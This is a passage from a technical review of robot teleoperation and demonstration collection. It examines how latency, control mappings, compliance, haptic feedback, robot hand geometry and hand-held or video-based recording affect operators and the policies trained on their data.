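For the 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms and 62 seconds with 800 ms. Over the whole range, each extra 100 ms added about 6 seconds. The delay probably caused extra movements as well as longer waits between them. If it had only lengthened the waits, the move-and-wait formula would imply about 60 movements per target. To finish in 13 seconds, operators without added delay would then have had to make more than four deliberate corrections every second, which is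 hardly possible. The team describes operators overshooting, waiting for the picture and then reversing.

The team found that reducing latency below about 100 ms saved little more time, and that operators could hardly perceive the remaining lag. Other experiments give less reason to treat 100 ms as a safe limit. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people used a surgical robot at delays from 0 to 300 ms. Their times differed significantly between 0 and 70 ms but not between 70 and 100 ms, and rose at longer delays. Ichihara and Miura's participants made larger stitching errors as the delay rose from 0 to 100 ms, although that analysis included only seven people.

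People can notice shorter delays than the Maniformer result suggests. Rank, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *Perception of Delay in Haptic Telepresence Systems*, cite earlier work in which people detected a lag of 30 to 40 ms between their hand movement and the picture. In their own experiment, people moved a handle against a simulated spring and detected a delay in the spring's force at 36 to 47 ms on average. They detected shorter delays when they moved faster or further, so an operator making slow, careful movements may be less likely to notice lag. An engineer could reasonably aim for a delay of 100 ms on ordinary pick-and-place tasks, but precise work may benefit from a shorter one.

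### Separating the operator's view from the robot's head

The delay must be shorter when the operator wears a headset. Rank and colleagues cite experiments in which people noticed a delay of less than 20 ms between turning their head and seeing the view change. Longer delays can cause motion sickness. If the picture comes directly from a camera on the robot's head, the operator's view cannot change until the robot has moved its neck and sent back a new image. The neck moves too slowly for this to happen within 20 ms.

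*Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the operator look around a 3D copy of the scene. The robot's neck is a six-joint arm carrying a phone that records colour and depth. A computer turns each recording into a point cloud, a set of coloured points placed where the camera measured a surface. When the operator turns their head, the computer draws the same points from the new angle in less than 7 ms. The robot's neck follows more slowly, at under 10 commands a second, and combines several small head movements into one. The computer updates the point cloud about ten times a second. After a quick turn, the operator may see gaps where the camera has not yet looked, but the rest of the scene stays in the right place.

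This removes the delay from looking around, but the operator still has to wait for the next update to see what the robot's hands have done. Eight people tried the system and an ordinary stereo video feed, in random order and without knowing which was the new design. With each, they recorded three demonstrations of taking a cup from a shelf and placing it on a saucer. The new system caused much less motion sickness, and six of the eight preferred it, but demonstrations with it took slightly longer. The depth measurements are noisy, so the scene looks rougher than video and fine manipulation can be difficult.

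### From lost time to training data

These experiments measure how delay affects operators, mostly by recording completion times. They don't show whether a policy trained on delayed demonstrations would also be slow. The Maniformer paper reports only completion times for the delayed trials. Xiong and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from their system to compare camera arrangements and ways of processing images, but they did not compare policies trained on recordings from the two headset displays.

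The two ways of coping with delay produce different recordings. In the 61.5-second example above, a rig that records 50 times a second would store 3,075 observations, and the operator would be waiting in 2,775 of them. A policy trained on all 3,075 could learn to wait too. But the robot hardly moves during a wait, so an engineer could delete most of the waiting observations and keep the 6 seconds of movement. The delay would then slow the policy much less than it slowed the operator.

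Recordings of continuous control with a short delay are harder to clean up because they contain no pauses for an engineer to cut. Suppose an operator starts to brake on seeing the gripper 5 cm from a peg. If the gripper moves at 10 cm per second and the total latency is 200 ms, it is only 3 cm from the peg when the command arrives. The recording then pairs the braking command with the robot's camera image at 3 cm. A policy that copies this pair will also brake at 3 cm, even on a robot with no delay.

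## Experiments on control inputs, touch and the mismatch between human and robot bodies

Even with no delay, an operator can command only what the input device picks up and feel only what it sends back, and the robot's joints and fingers differ from the operator's. The evidence on these limits is uneven. Engineers can compute a robot's reach from the geometry of its joints, without an operator. Trials with one or two skilled operators show what a control method makes possible, but not how much it would help other operators. Studies with a dozen or more participants give a better idea of that, but many participants are beginners with a few minutes' practice, whereas people who collect robot data do it for whole shifts.

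### Moving body parts one at a time or together

A wheeled robot with two arms may also have a waist and a neck to control, but the operator has only two hands. If all the commands go through hand controllers, the operator has to switch modes to drive the base, then bend the waist, then reach. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team compared three ways of dividing this work. In the first, the hand controllers drove every body part. In the second, software worked out the waist's movement from the positions the operator set for the hands and head. The third kept this software and also let the operator steer the base and the robot's head by moving the headset, so the hand controllers drove only the arms and grippers.

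The team ran 30 trials per layout on each of two tasks. The first was to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time fell from 35.7 seconds with the first layout to 26.7 with the second and 16.7 with the third. The second task was to wipe two separate spots on a table, and the median times were 27.0, 19.3 and 15.3 seconds. Compared with the first layout, the third cut the median time by 53% on the floor pick and 43% on the wiping.

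Part of the saving comes from automation rather than from giving the operator more channels. In the second layout the operator no longer commands the waist, and that change alone saved 9.0 of the 19.0 seconds on the floor pick and 7.7 of the 11.7 seconds on the wiping. The headset saved the rest, and with it the operator still gave the commands but could give several at once. The headset helped more on the floor pick than on the wiping, perhaps because the robot had to turn round.

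Even when a layout allowed simultaneous movement, beginners in the team's logs tended to move one body part at a time. Over weeks of practice, operators learned to overlap movements. The third layout also requires a headset, which tires operators much sooner than a screen does.

### From hand movement to robot movement

With an absolute mapping from hand to robot, the target position for the gripper is

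$$p_{\text{robot}}(t) = c + s\,p_{\text{hand}}(t)$$

where $c$ is a fixed offset and $s$ a scale. With a relative mapping it is

$$p_{\text{robot}}(t) = p_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + s\,\big[p_{\text{hand}}(t) - p_{\text{hand}}(t_0)\big]$$

where $t_0$ is the moment the operator last engaged the control. Disengaging and re-engaging, known as clutching, sets a new $t_0$.

If an operator can comfortably move a hand 40 cm but the gripper has to travel 1.2 m, an absolute mapping needs a scale of 3. A 2 mm hand tremor then becomes 6 mm at the gripper. A relative mapping can keep the scale at 1, but the operator has to make three sweeps and clutch twice, disengaging the control each time to move the hand back. If each clutch takes a second, the robot stands still for two seconds of the demonstration for reasons unrelated to the task.

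The Maniformer team recommends absolute mapping for large, continuous movements, and relative mapping for small workspaces or for operators who often need to shift position. The team bases this advice on experience and replays of recorded movements, which are weaker evidence than the timings of the three layouts.

Because a SpaceMouse controls the gripper's velocity, the hand never runs out of room and the operator doesn't need to clutch. The drawback is that the hand's movement no longer resembles the robot's. Zhou tested what this costs with 25 people, most of them with little or no experience of robots. Each person steered the same seven-joint arm with a VR controller, using a relative mapping, and with a SpaceMouse. (The headset only tracked the controller. Nobody worked in a virtual scene.)

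Two of the tasks were static and could be done with slow, separate movements. The other two were dynamic and each required one continuous motion: flipping an object in a pan, and pulling a sheet of paper from under a bottle without moving the bottle. Participants had up to five attempts per task and stopped at their first success.

On the static tasks, success rates were 94.0% and 77.7% with the VR controller and 84.0% and 76.7% with the SpaceMouse, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gaps were larger on the dynamic tasks. Participants succeeded in 50.9% of attempts at the paper task with the VR controller and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse, and in 31.2% and 0% of attempts at the flip task. Average times were also shorter with the VR controller on all four tasks, though for anyone who never succeeded at a task, Zhou used the average length of their failed attempts. Most participants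 (92%) preferred the VR controller.

According to Zhou, the flip needs a sudden turn of the wrist. The VR interface passed on that turn as a sharp command, while the SpaceMouse smoothed it into uniform motion. The arm could flip the object, as it did with the VR controller, but demonstrations collected from these participants with a SpaceMouse would have included no successful flip for a policy to copy. The paper task exposed a limit of the robot instead. With the VR controller, people often pulled the sheet out but exceeded the arm's speed limit and triggered a safety stop.

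Every participant used the VR controller first, because pilot tests suggested that this order was safer. Fatigue may therefore have lowered the SpaceMouse scores, though practice on the same tasks should have raised them. The comparison provides little evidence about how people would perform after months of using a SpaceMouse. But practice seems unlikely to make the flip easy if the device removes the jerk that the flip requires.

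### Stiff and compliant control

Once the robot touches something, its path is no longer entirely up to the operator. Under stiff position control, a robot tries to reach the commanded position and pushes hard against whatever is in the way. Under compliant control it gives way, roughly like a spring:

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{command}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness and $F$ is the force the robot applies. Engineers can produce this behaviour with impedance control or admittance control. In impedance control, the motors apply a chosen force when the robot deviates from its commanded position. In admittance control, the robot measures the force on it and shifts its target position accordingly.

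Opening a door shows why this matters. Suppose the handle is 80 cm from the hinge and the operator pulls it straight back by 30 cm. The commanded point is then

$$\sqrt{80^2 + 30^2} \approx 85.4 \text{ cm}$$

from the hinge, but the handle can only move on an arc of 80 cm. The command is 5.4 cm away from anywhere the gripper can go. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the robot strains against the hinge with about 109 newtons, roughly the weight of 11 kg. With a stiffness of 500, the force is about 27 newtons and the door simply swings. The operator made the same imprecise movement in both cases.

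The Maniformer team compared position control with compliant control, which it calls force control, on four tasks. One experienced operator did 30 trials of a task in each mode. The peak forces come from representative trials.

| Task | Success, position control | Success, force control | Peak force, position control | Peak force, force control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11.2 N | 12.1 N |
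| Opening a door | 83.3% | 100% | 120.5 N | 34.6 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80.0% | 100% | 94.4 N | 29.2 N |
| Carrying a box with two hands (left / right) | 86.7% | 100% | 72.6 / 85.3 N | 32.7 / 25.7 N |

The gap in success on each task is only four to six failures in 30 trials, but across the three contact tasks it is 15 failures in 90 trials versus none. The lower forces fit the spring explanation. The trials can't show how a beginner would do. Compliance might help a beginner more, because a beginner's commands are less accurate, or the beginner might fail for reasons that compliance doesn't address.

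Compliance did not improve block stacking, where a soft arm is more easily pushed out of position. A 10-newton disturbance moves an arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m by 2 cm, but one with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m by only 5 mm. Stiff control is better for tasks where the robot mostly moves through free air and has to place things exactly. The Maniformer team estimates that 18.5% of its 207,030 recorded hours involve tasks that clearly require compliance, and that a further 38.7% would benefit from it.

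A robot can also be stiff in one direction and soft in another. Yuan, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Force-Modulated Dexterity*, built a controller for an arm with a many-jointed hand that adds a correction to the operator's command only along chosen directions. The size $\xi$ of the correction follows

$$m\ddot{\xi} + d\dot{\xi} + k\xi = e$$

where $e$ is the difference between the measured force and the desired one, and $m$, $d$ and $k$ are a virtual mass, damping and stiffness. When the robot cuts paper with a knife, the operator's motion along the cut goes through unchanged. The blade yields to sideways forces from either side, and it backs away from the table only when it presses harder than a set limit.

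For turning a screwdriver, the controller keeps each fingertip near a target grip force and passes on the operator's turning motion unaltered. The average rotation per episode rose from 4.2 turns with stiff control to 34.7. In a small user study, operators also collected more successful demonstrations per hour with the new controller after brief practice. These gains are large, but the controller does more than soften the arm, since it also makes grip adjustments that the operator can't feel the need for. Dengxiong and colleagues also used touch sensors to correct commands automatically, damping risky movements and adding small adjustments. This raised the rate of grasping bottles and cups from 8.5 to 9.6 a minute. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) uses a learned policy to choose the stiffness.

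### Returning touch to the operator

An interface can let the operator feel contact instead of handling it for them. This works best when the task is to produce a particular force. In *An Experimental Modular Instrument With a Haptic Feedback Framework for Robotic Surgery* (2026), ten people tried to hold a surgical tool at either a gentle force of 0.6 newtons or a firm force of 1.2 newtons. They succeeded in 27% of trials when they could only watch through a camera, and in 54% when they could also feel the force.

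The gains are smaller and less certain in ordinary manipulation. In *ViHaTeleop*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) put vibrating rings on three of the operator's fingers. The rings vibrated harder as the robot's fingertip pads deformed more. Nine people, six of them new to teleoperation, did each of six tasks five times with vibration and five times without, in random order.

Success rates rose with vibration on all six tasks. The smallest gain was 2.2 percentage points, for moving a potato chip (46.7% to 48.9%), and the largest was 15.6, for passing a container between two simulated hands (51.1% to 66.7%). The rate for moving an egg rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. None of these differences was significant by itself, and with 45 trials per condition, even the largest is only seven extra successes. If vibration made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise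 about 1 time in 64. But the same nine people did all the tasks, so the six results aren't independent.

Vibration had a mixed effect on speed. Operators were 12% to 13% faster at moving the egg and inserting a peg, but slower on the other four tasks, including the handover, which took 30.4 seconds instead of 21.6. Zhu and colleagues suggest that operators pause to interpret the signal at each new contact, which adds up in longer tasks. The times also cover only successful trials, so vibration could have raised the average without slowing anyone down if it helped some slow attempts succeed that would otherwise have failed.

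An operator can tell from a buzz that the robot has touched something, but not on which side. In *HapCompass*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a device that also conveys direction. A small motor vibrates more sharply one way than the other, which people feel as a pull, and a second motor turns the first to aim the pull. In a test with four directions, twelve blindfolded people identified the correct one 84.4% of the time.

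Two experts then used it to push a fragile wooden key into a tight lock. They succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with vision alone, 14 with a buzz that had no direction, and all 20 with the directional signal. For plugging in a USB connector, the counts were 56, 52 and 59 out of 60, so the plain buzz did slightly worse than vision alone. Four non-experts pushed dry spaghetti through rice, past hidden blocks, and got it to the bottom unbroken in 23 of 40 trials with vision alone and 24 with the directional signal. The directional signal clearly helped only in the key task, which was done by two people who knew the system well.

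A standard VR controller with a simple buzz did nearly as well on the key (18 of 20) and equally well on the USB connector. But the other conditions tracked the bare hand with a camera, which is less steady than tracking a controller, so better tracking may explain some of the apparent effect of touch.

The largest of these user studies, *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026), had twelve participants move simulated cubes that slipped if the gripper held them too loosely and broke if it squeezed too hard. Participants compared no feedback, a colour signal on the gripper, air pressure on their fingertips in proportion to the grip, and wrist signals in which a squeeze meant a secure grasp and a buzz warned that the cube was about to break. They moved about the same number of cubes in every condition. Fingertip pressure reduced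 the average grip force by about 11% and the colour signal reduced it by 8%, so operators could get much of that benefit from a visual signal.

With 20 participants and a second hand holding a slippery container, feedback again made no difference to the number of cubes moved. People broke an average of 7.4 cubes with the wrist signals and 10.7 with no feedback, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They did report being much more aware of what the robot and the objects were doing. Huang and colleagues think the speed of the hand limited how many cubes people could move in the one-handed task, which would explain why feedback didn't increase the number. In a first study, the air-driven wristband responded so slowly that some warnings arrived after the cube had broken.

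Feedback can also make up for a poor view. In *ACE-F* (2025), operators stacking simulated objects used the force of contact to judge depth, which Black's students struggled to do on a single delayed monitor. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, vibration tended to improve people's sense of contact more when they watched a fixed screen than when they stood beside the robot.

Comparisons between whole devices are harder to interpret. *TacGELLO* (2026) conveys fingertip contact to the operator through the trigger of a 3D-printed leader arm, but the conditions in its trials also differed in other ways, and the paper leaves the effect of touch unresolved. Three operators using *FOMI* (2026), a hand-held gripper that transmits force, completed 86.6% of attempts with no robot present, compared with about 64.6% using each of two other devices. Those devices also differ from FOMI in ways unrelated to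 touch.

### Reaching a point and reaching it at the right angle

A robot arm near full stretch may be able to reach a point from only one direction. Picking up a cup or wiping a table requires a particular direction, so the arm may be able to reach the object but not do the task. Similarly, people can often touch a jar on a high shelf but can't unscrew its lid there.

The Maniformer team calculated how much this matters for 25 two-armed robots, using computer models of their joints. For each of 10,075 positions around a robot, software tried pointing the tool in many directions and looked for joint angles that would achieve each one. A position counts as reachable if at least one direction works, and its coverage is the share of directions that work. For example, a position with 16 workable directions out of 64 is reachable but has only 25% coverage.

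The first two columns of results below cover a vertical slice through the right shoulder. The last two cover the space just above a table, set at the best height for each type of robot, and include only directions within 45 degrees of straight down or straight ahead.

| Type of robot | Positions reached | Average coverage | Coverage, tool pointing down | Coverage, tool pointing forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
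| Arms mounted on a table | 91% | 75% | 80% | 55% |
| Wheeled robot with a lift | 53% | 33% | 63% | 68% |
| Humanoid | 55% | 41% | 52% | 58% |

The humanoid and the wheeled robot have almost the same reach, but above a table the wheeled robot is better in both directions. The humanoid has the lowest coverage for picking things up from above, which is how robots do much of their tabletop work.

A moving waist can make up for this. The team computed the area that a typical humanoid arm could reach with the tool at a fixed angle. Letting the shoulder shift by up to 15 cm, instead of keeping it fixed, made this area 3.4 to 5.5 times as large, depending on the angle. In recordings of human movement, people bent forward and twisted at the waist 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as they leaned sideways, so a designer limited to two waist motors should probably leave out the sideways lean. The extra reach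 is less useful if the operator has to stop the arms and change modes to get it, as in the first of the team's control layouts.

A longer tool is a simpler way to extend reach. Lengthening it from 14.3 to 24.3 cm raised the number of reachable positions from 2,761 to 3,851, or 39%. But for targets that both tools could reach, the longer one pushed the arm's joints closer to their limits. A joint may then have no travel left when the operator needs to correct the angle slightly.

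These figures are all calculated. They show where an operator will have to shift the robot's body or approach from an awkward side, but they don't measure how long that takes or how often a demonstration fails because of it.

### Fitting human fingers to robot hands

The hand adds a mismatch of its own. A robot hand may have fewer fingers than the operator's, a shorter thumb or a much wider palm, so software has to translate one hand's pose into the other's. This translation is called retargeting. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *ImMimic*, used a common form of it to process videos of people. For each video frame, the software finds the robot's joint angles $q_t$ by solving

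$$\min_{q_t} \sum_{i} \left\| \alpha\,p_t^i - f_i(q_t) \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| q_t - q_{t-1} \right\|^2$$

Here $p_t^i$ is the position of a point on the human hand, such as a fingertip, and $f_i(q_t)$ is where the matching point on the robot hand would be. The factor $\alpha$ accounts for the difference in size between the two hands. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes sudden jumps from one frame to the next. The joint angles must stay within the robot's limits.

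The formula treats a 1 cm error at the thumb like a 1 cm error anywhere else. When a person pinches a card, the tips of the thumb and index finger meet. If the robot's thumb is 1 cm too short, the solution with the smallest total error can leave a gap between the tips, so the card falls out. Some systems therefore count fingertip errors more heavily as the thumb approaches a finger.

For live teleoperation, Liu and colleagues matched the directions of the robot's finger segments, rather than their positions, to those of the operator's. The robot's fingers then point the same way as the operator's even if their lengths differ. But the difference in length puts the fingertips in different places, so operators have to watch the robot's fingertips and can't rely on their sense of where their own are.

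Even fingertips in the right place can touch an object with their edges. Zhu and colleagues added a term that penalises this:

$$w \sum_{j} \left( n_{\text{thumb}} \cdot n_j + 1 \right)^2$$

Each $n$ is a unit vector pointing straight out from a fingertip. When the thumb and finger $j$ face each other directly, the dot product of their vectors is $-1$ and the penalty is zero. Four people tried the penalty on a simulated stacking task. With it, success with the blue cube rose from 35% to 50% without vibration and from 55% to 75% with vibration. Success with the yellow cube never exceeded 10% in any condition. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but the blue-cube result suggests that the retargeting software can matter as much as the sense of touch.

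Liu and colleagues also recorded how well teleoperation worked with four hands on the same robot arm. Two were two-finger grippers, the Robotiq and the Fin Ray, and the others were the four-finger Allegro hand and the five-finger Ability hand. A camera tracked the operator's hand in each case. The table gives the success rate and average demonstration time for each, with a person's bare hand for comparison.

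| Hand | Pick and place | Push a cube | Use a hammer | Flip a bagel with a spatula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare human hand | 100%, 2.7 s | 100%, 1.6 s | 100%, 4.7 s | 98%, 2.5 s |
| Robotiq gripper | 82%, 8.3 s | 88%, 9.2 s | 48%, 12.7 s | 28%, 7.5 s |
| Fin Ray gripper | 83%, 12.9 s | 88%, 17.0 s | 52%, 16.2 s | 46%, 11.0 s |
| Allegro hand | 70%, 15.4 s | 86%, 11.0 s | 4%, 21.3 s | 32%, 14.8 s |
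| Ability hand | 68%, 16.1 s | 91%, 10.1 s | 22%, 18.3 s | 45%, 13.9 s |

Tasks took 2.7 to 10.7 times as long by teleoperation as by bare hand. Huang and colleagues cite a similar gap on a standard dexterity test, in which a person moved 87 blocks a minute by hand and 19 by teleoperation. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the mismatch between bodies, because the operator also lost the sense of touch and had to work through tracking software and delay. Differences between the four robot hands are better evidence of that effect, since the arm and tracking method stayed the same.

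Success at pushing a cube varied little among the four robot hands, from 86% to 91%. In the hammer task, operators succeeded about half the time with either gripper, but 22% of the time with the Ability hand and 4% with the Allegro, partly because the fingered hands needed precise wrist adjustments. At the measured rates, collecting 50 successful hammer demonstrations would take about 18 minutes with bare hands, 48 minutes with the Robotiq gripper and nearly seven hours with the Allegro hand.

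A hand that looks more human isn't necessarily easier for a human to control. Liu and colleagues also measured how far the robot's movements differed from retargeted human movements in the same tasks, and the difference was larger for the two hands with fingers than for the two grippers. They attribute this partly to how each hand is mounted on the arm and how the arm moves. The hands' shapes also caused problems when trained policies later controlled them. The Ability hand's short thumb led its index finger to knock the hammer out of line, and the Allegro hand was too large to grip the spatula firmly.

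## Records from large collection operations and the turn to recording people directly

Operators become much faster over weeks of regular work. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team reports on six operators who collected data continuously using a flat screen. They began at about 180 to 400 successful items per working hour and reached 790 to 1,030 within five to seven weeks. Practice made them 2 to 4.5 times as fast, compared with a 2.1-fold speedup from switching from the slowest to the fastest control layout in the team's floor-picking trials.

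An experiment with beginners may therefore overstate how slow a device will be in regular use. It may also rank two devices wrongly if one is easier to learn and the other is faster after practice. Unless someone removes them, an operator's hesitant recordings from the first week end up in the same training set as the fluent ones from the sixth.

Operating records are also hard to interpret because tasks, operators and equipment tend to change together. Suppose beginners complete 300 items an hour and veterans 900, and a site gives its new headsets only to the veterans. The logs will show three times the output with the new headsets even if the headsets make no difference. Following the same six people avoids this mistake, but their items may have become easier over the weeks, or their equipment better, and people who struggled may have left before the fifth week.

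Records are more useful for showing which problems are common. The Maniformer team sorted 20,253 task entries by the kind of contact involved and estimated that 18.5% of its collection hours clearly need compliant control. Further hours, spent on tasks such as folding, pressing and tight fits, would benefit from it. Together, the two groups make up more than half of the team's collection time, so its trials of compliant control are relevant to much of its daily work. The count doesn't measure how often operators failed without compliant control.

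### Long shifts and large datasets

The team also measured how long people could work before reporting discomfort, in nine sessions with each display. The averages were 62 minutes with a flat screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a headset. These averages leave out two sessions with the 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes) and two with the headset (3 and 8 minutes), which the team treated as outliers. Those sessions might still matter to an employer, because they show how soon some people feel discomfort. Including them lowers the averages to 54 minutes with the 3D screen and 16 with the headset.

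A headset also allowed the fastest control layout, which took 16.7 seconds per floor pick, compared with 26.7 for the next best. If the slower layout works with a screen, an operator could make about 139 picks in a 62-minute screen session and 68 in a 19-minute headset session. If the break after either kind of session were the same length, operators would make more picks over a day with the headset as long as that break was shorter than about 22 minutes.

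Operators' workdays are much longer than either session. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who sometimes spends an entire eight-hour day repeating the same coffee pour.

Some sites now collect data on an industrial scale. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics says its RoboMIND dataset contains more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed manipulation across more than 700 tasks (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). The company also reports that its training base houses over 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside partners. According to an incomplete count that Zhang cites, China had more than 70 such bases in operation by the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction.

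Other projects take the robots into homes. BitRobot Foundation's *HIW500* offers more than 500 hours of humanoids doing chores such as restocking fridges and hanging up keys, with over 148,000 labelled subtasks. Claru's catalogue entry for the *In-The-Wild Humanoid Dataset* lists more than 23,000 teleoperated episodes from homes in Southeast Asia. Together, these figures would put the average episode at about 78 seconds, several times as long as a typical ALOHA demonstration.

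Estimates of how much data the industry needs are rough. Zhang cites a brokerage's estimate that it needs at least 10 million hours and that the world has less than 5% of that. Zhang also cites another estimate that China alone has about 500,000 hours, which would already be the full 5%. Even that minimum of 10 million hours would be expensive to collect by teleoperation. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, obtained 14 minutes of teleoperated footage per person-hour. At that rate, 10 million hours would take about 21,000 people working full-time for a year.

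### Hand-held grippers

In robot-free recording, people do the task themselves while cameras, gloves or hand-held grippers record them. The best-known device is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2024. A person holds a two-finger gripper with a wide-angle camera mounted on it and uses it to pick up a cup or fold a shirt. Software works out the gripper's path through the room from the video and motion-sensor data.

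This produces camera images, gripper positions and finger openings, but no robot commands. The computer derives those from the path. If $T_t$ is the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$, the action that leads to its pose $k$ steps later is

$$T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+k}$$

The movement between the two poses is measured from the gripper itself, for example 2 cm forward with a slight tilt. It contains no joint angles, so different arms can use it. The robot carries a matching gripper and camera, and its controller finds the joint angles for each movement. *FOMI* trained a policy on 25 hand-held recordings of opening a pouch and ran it on another make of arm with the same gripper and camera, where it succeeded in 68.2% of trials.

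A person using a hand-held gripper avoids network delay, slow robot motors and control modes. They can bend, reach and turn in one movement. They can also feel contact, although how well depends on the mechanism. FOMI's scissor-like handles pass on half to two thirds of the force at the gripper.

The main new difficulty is accuracy. According to *HiFi-UMI* (2026), the tracking software can fail when the video blurs or the surroundings have few visible details, and its errors grow over long recordings. Many devices also estimate the grippers' relative position indirectly, which matters most when both hands work on the same object. Simple AI, which developed HiFi-UMI, put cameras on the operator's head and added more to each gripper, and reports an accuracy of 3 mm.

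Better tracking of a hand-held gripper doesn't recover how hard the person pushed. ALOHA captures a push as the gap between the positions of the leader and follower arms, but a hand-held gripper has only one position, so the recorded path is nearly the same whether the person presses it against a table gently or hard. FOMI's operators can feel the force, but the device doesn't record it for the policy.

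A small amount of teleoperation can help here. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy trained only on hand-held recordings completed a contact task in 11 of 25 trials (44%). Adding teleoperated recordings, and a mechanism for switching to what the policy had learned from them, raised success to 76%. Making the robot softer, with no other change, lowered success to 24%, so a different stiffness setting could not replace the missing information.

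Hand-held recording can also bring back the problem of people acting on information the policy doesn't have. A person holding a gripper can look around freely, while the policy may receive only the images from the cameras on the robot's wrists. If the person reaches straight for a block that those cameras don't capture, the recording is missing the information that guided the reach, as in the recordings Maniformer operators made while standing in the room.

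### Wearable devices and first-person video

Two-finger grippers can't record individual finger movements. DexUMI, which followed UMI, therefore puts the person's hand in a wearable exoskeleton. If the exoskeleton's joints match those of the robot hand, it also stops the person from making finger movements that the robot couldn't copy. However, each robot hand design may need its own exoskeleton.

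Other wearables record the whole body. For *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), people wore body trackers and a neck-mounted camera set to the height of the robot's camera. The dataset, HumanVerse-500, has 500 hours of video and movement from 827 types of task. The people in these recordings walk, bend and reach at the same time, which rarely happens when an operator has to steer a humanoid's base with thumbsticks. But people balance and bend differently from humanoids. *Request Access to ModalityNet Dataset*, which covers another human-motion collection, tells users to convert the motion for their robot and check the result.

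People can record first-person video, as in the 2026 collection EgoVerse, with bare hands and little more than a camera. Their movements are natural and fast, but software has to infer the hand's pose, the robot's action and how firmly to grip. Some collections provide little information to help with this. BitRobot's *RoboCap IKEA 500*, a set of furniture-assembly recordings, comes without task labels, hand poses or the positions of the parts. It also lacks camera calibration, so users can't readily measure distances from the images.

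Lee and colleagues convert video of people into robot demonstrations in three stages. Software first selects frames where both wrists have slowed down and the hands appear sharp, and an image model replaces the person's arms with the robot's in those frames. A video model then fills in the motion between them, guided by a skeleton of the person's hand. Finally, an inverse dynamics model, a network trained to infer the joint commands that lead from one image to a later one, adds the robot actions.

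The team tested those actions by replaying 66 converted recordings in simulation. The robot completed the task in 69.7% of them, compared with 34.8% when software translated the person's hand pose directly into joint angles. With direct translation, the robot hand usually got close to the object but often failed to grasp it securely.

The converted videos also let a robot learn tasks that no operator had demonstrated. On one robot, a policy trained on teleoperated recordings of four one-armed tasks scored 3.1% on seven other tasks, three of which required both arms. After the team added converted videos of all eleven tasks, the score rose to 73.0%. The new policy was also somewhat quicker, averaging 11.9 seconds to place an object in the original four tasks instead of 14.2, probably because the people in the videos moved about 25% faster than the teleoperated robot.

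### Telling people what the robot can do

During teleoperation, the robot's limits are obvious because the robot stops or lags. A person holding a gripper gets no such warning and may move too fast for the robot or beyond its reach. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) addressed this by scoring each movement.

They first had the robot follow random paths and trained two models on the results. For each step of a person's demonstration, an inverse model estimates the command that would take the robot to the next pose. A forward model then predicts where that command would actually take it. For each of the six components of the pose (three of position and three of orientation), the score is

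$$f_{t,d} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde{p}_{t+1,d} - p_{t+1,d}|}{\sigma_f}\right)$$

where $p_{t+1,d}$ is component $d$ of the person's next pose, $\tilde{p}_{t+1,d}$ is the prediction for the robot, and $\sigma_f$ sets how much error the score tolerates. A perfect match scores 1, and an error equal to $\sigma_f$ scores 0.37. The system averages the six scores. If the average drops to 0.3 or below, the gripper's handle vibrates, and it vibrates harder as the score falls further. After each attempt, a screen shows the path coloured by score.

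Fifteen people recorded two tasks with a hand-held gripper, first without feedback and then with vibration, a coloured path or both. The team trained separate policies for each person and measured how often the robot succeeded.

| Feedback to the person | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Coloured path | 78% | 60% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

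The coloured path helped more with insertion, where people often strayed outside the robot's workspace and could study their mistakes afterwards. Vibration helped more with tracing, where people often exceeded the robot's speed limit and could slow down at once. However, people who received only vibration found that tracing took more effort and was more frustrating.

Everyone did the round without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. It seems unlikely to explain most of it, since without feedback people had no way to find out what the robot could do. The policies trained with feedback also gave less weight to low-scoring movements, but this hardly affected success when the full set of recordings was used.

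Because the system averages the six scores, a movement that the robot can't make in one component but can make perfectly in the other five still scores at least 0.83, so the handle doesn't vibrate, though the coloured display can show each component separately. The system also ignores the opening and closing of the gripper, and someone still has to run the real robot long enough to train the two models.

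### Comparing the two at equal effort

Human recordings take less labor to make, so a comparison with equal numbers of demonstrations can understate their value. Lee and colleagues also counted working time. Teleoperation needed two people and produced 38 recordings per person-hour, while one person could film 214 in an hour. The team trained the same type of policy on different mixtures of these recordings for four pick-and-place tasks and tested each policy 112 times.

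| Training data | Demonstrations per task | Person-hours, all four tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 10 | 1.05 | 18.8% |
| Human video | 50 | 0.93 | 35.7% |
| Human video | 100 | 1.87 | 51.8% |
| Teleoperation | 50 | 5.26 | 47.3% |
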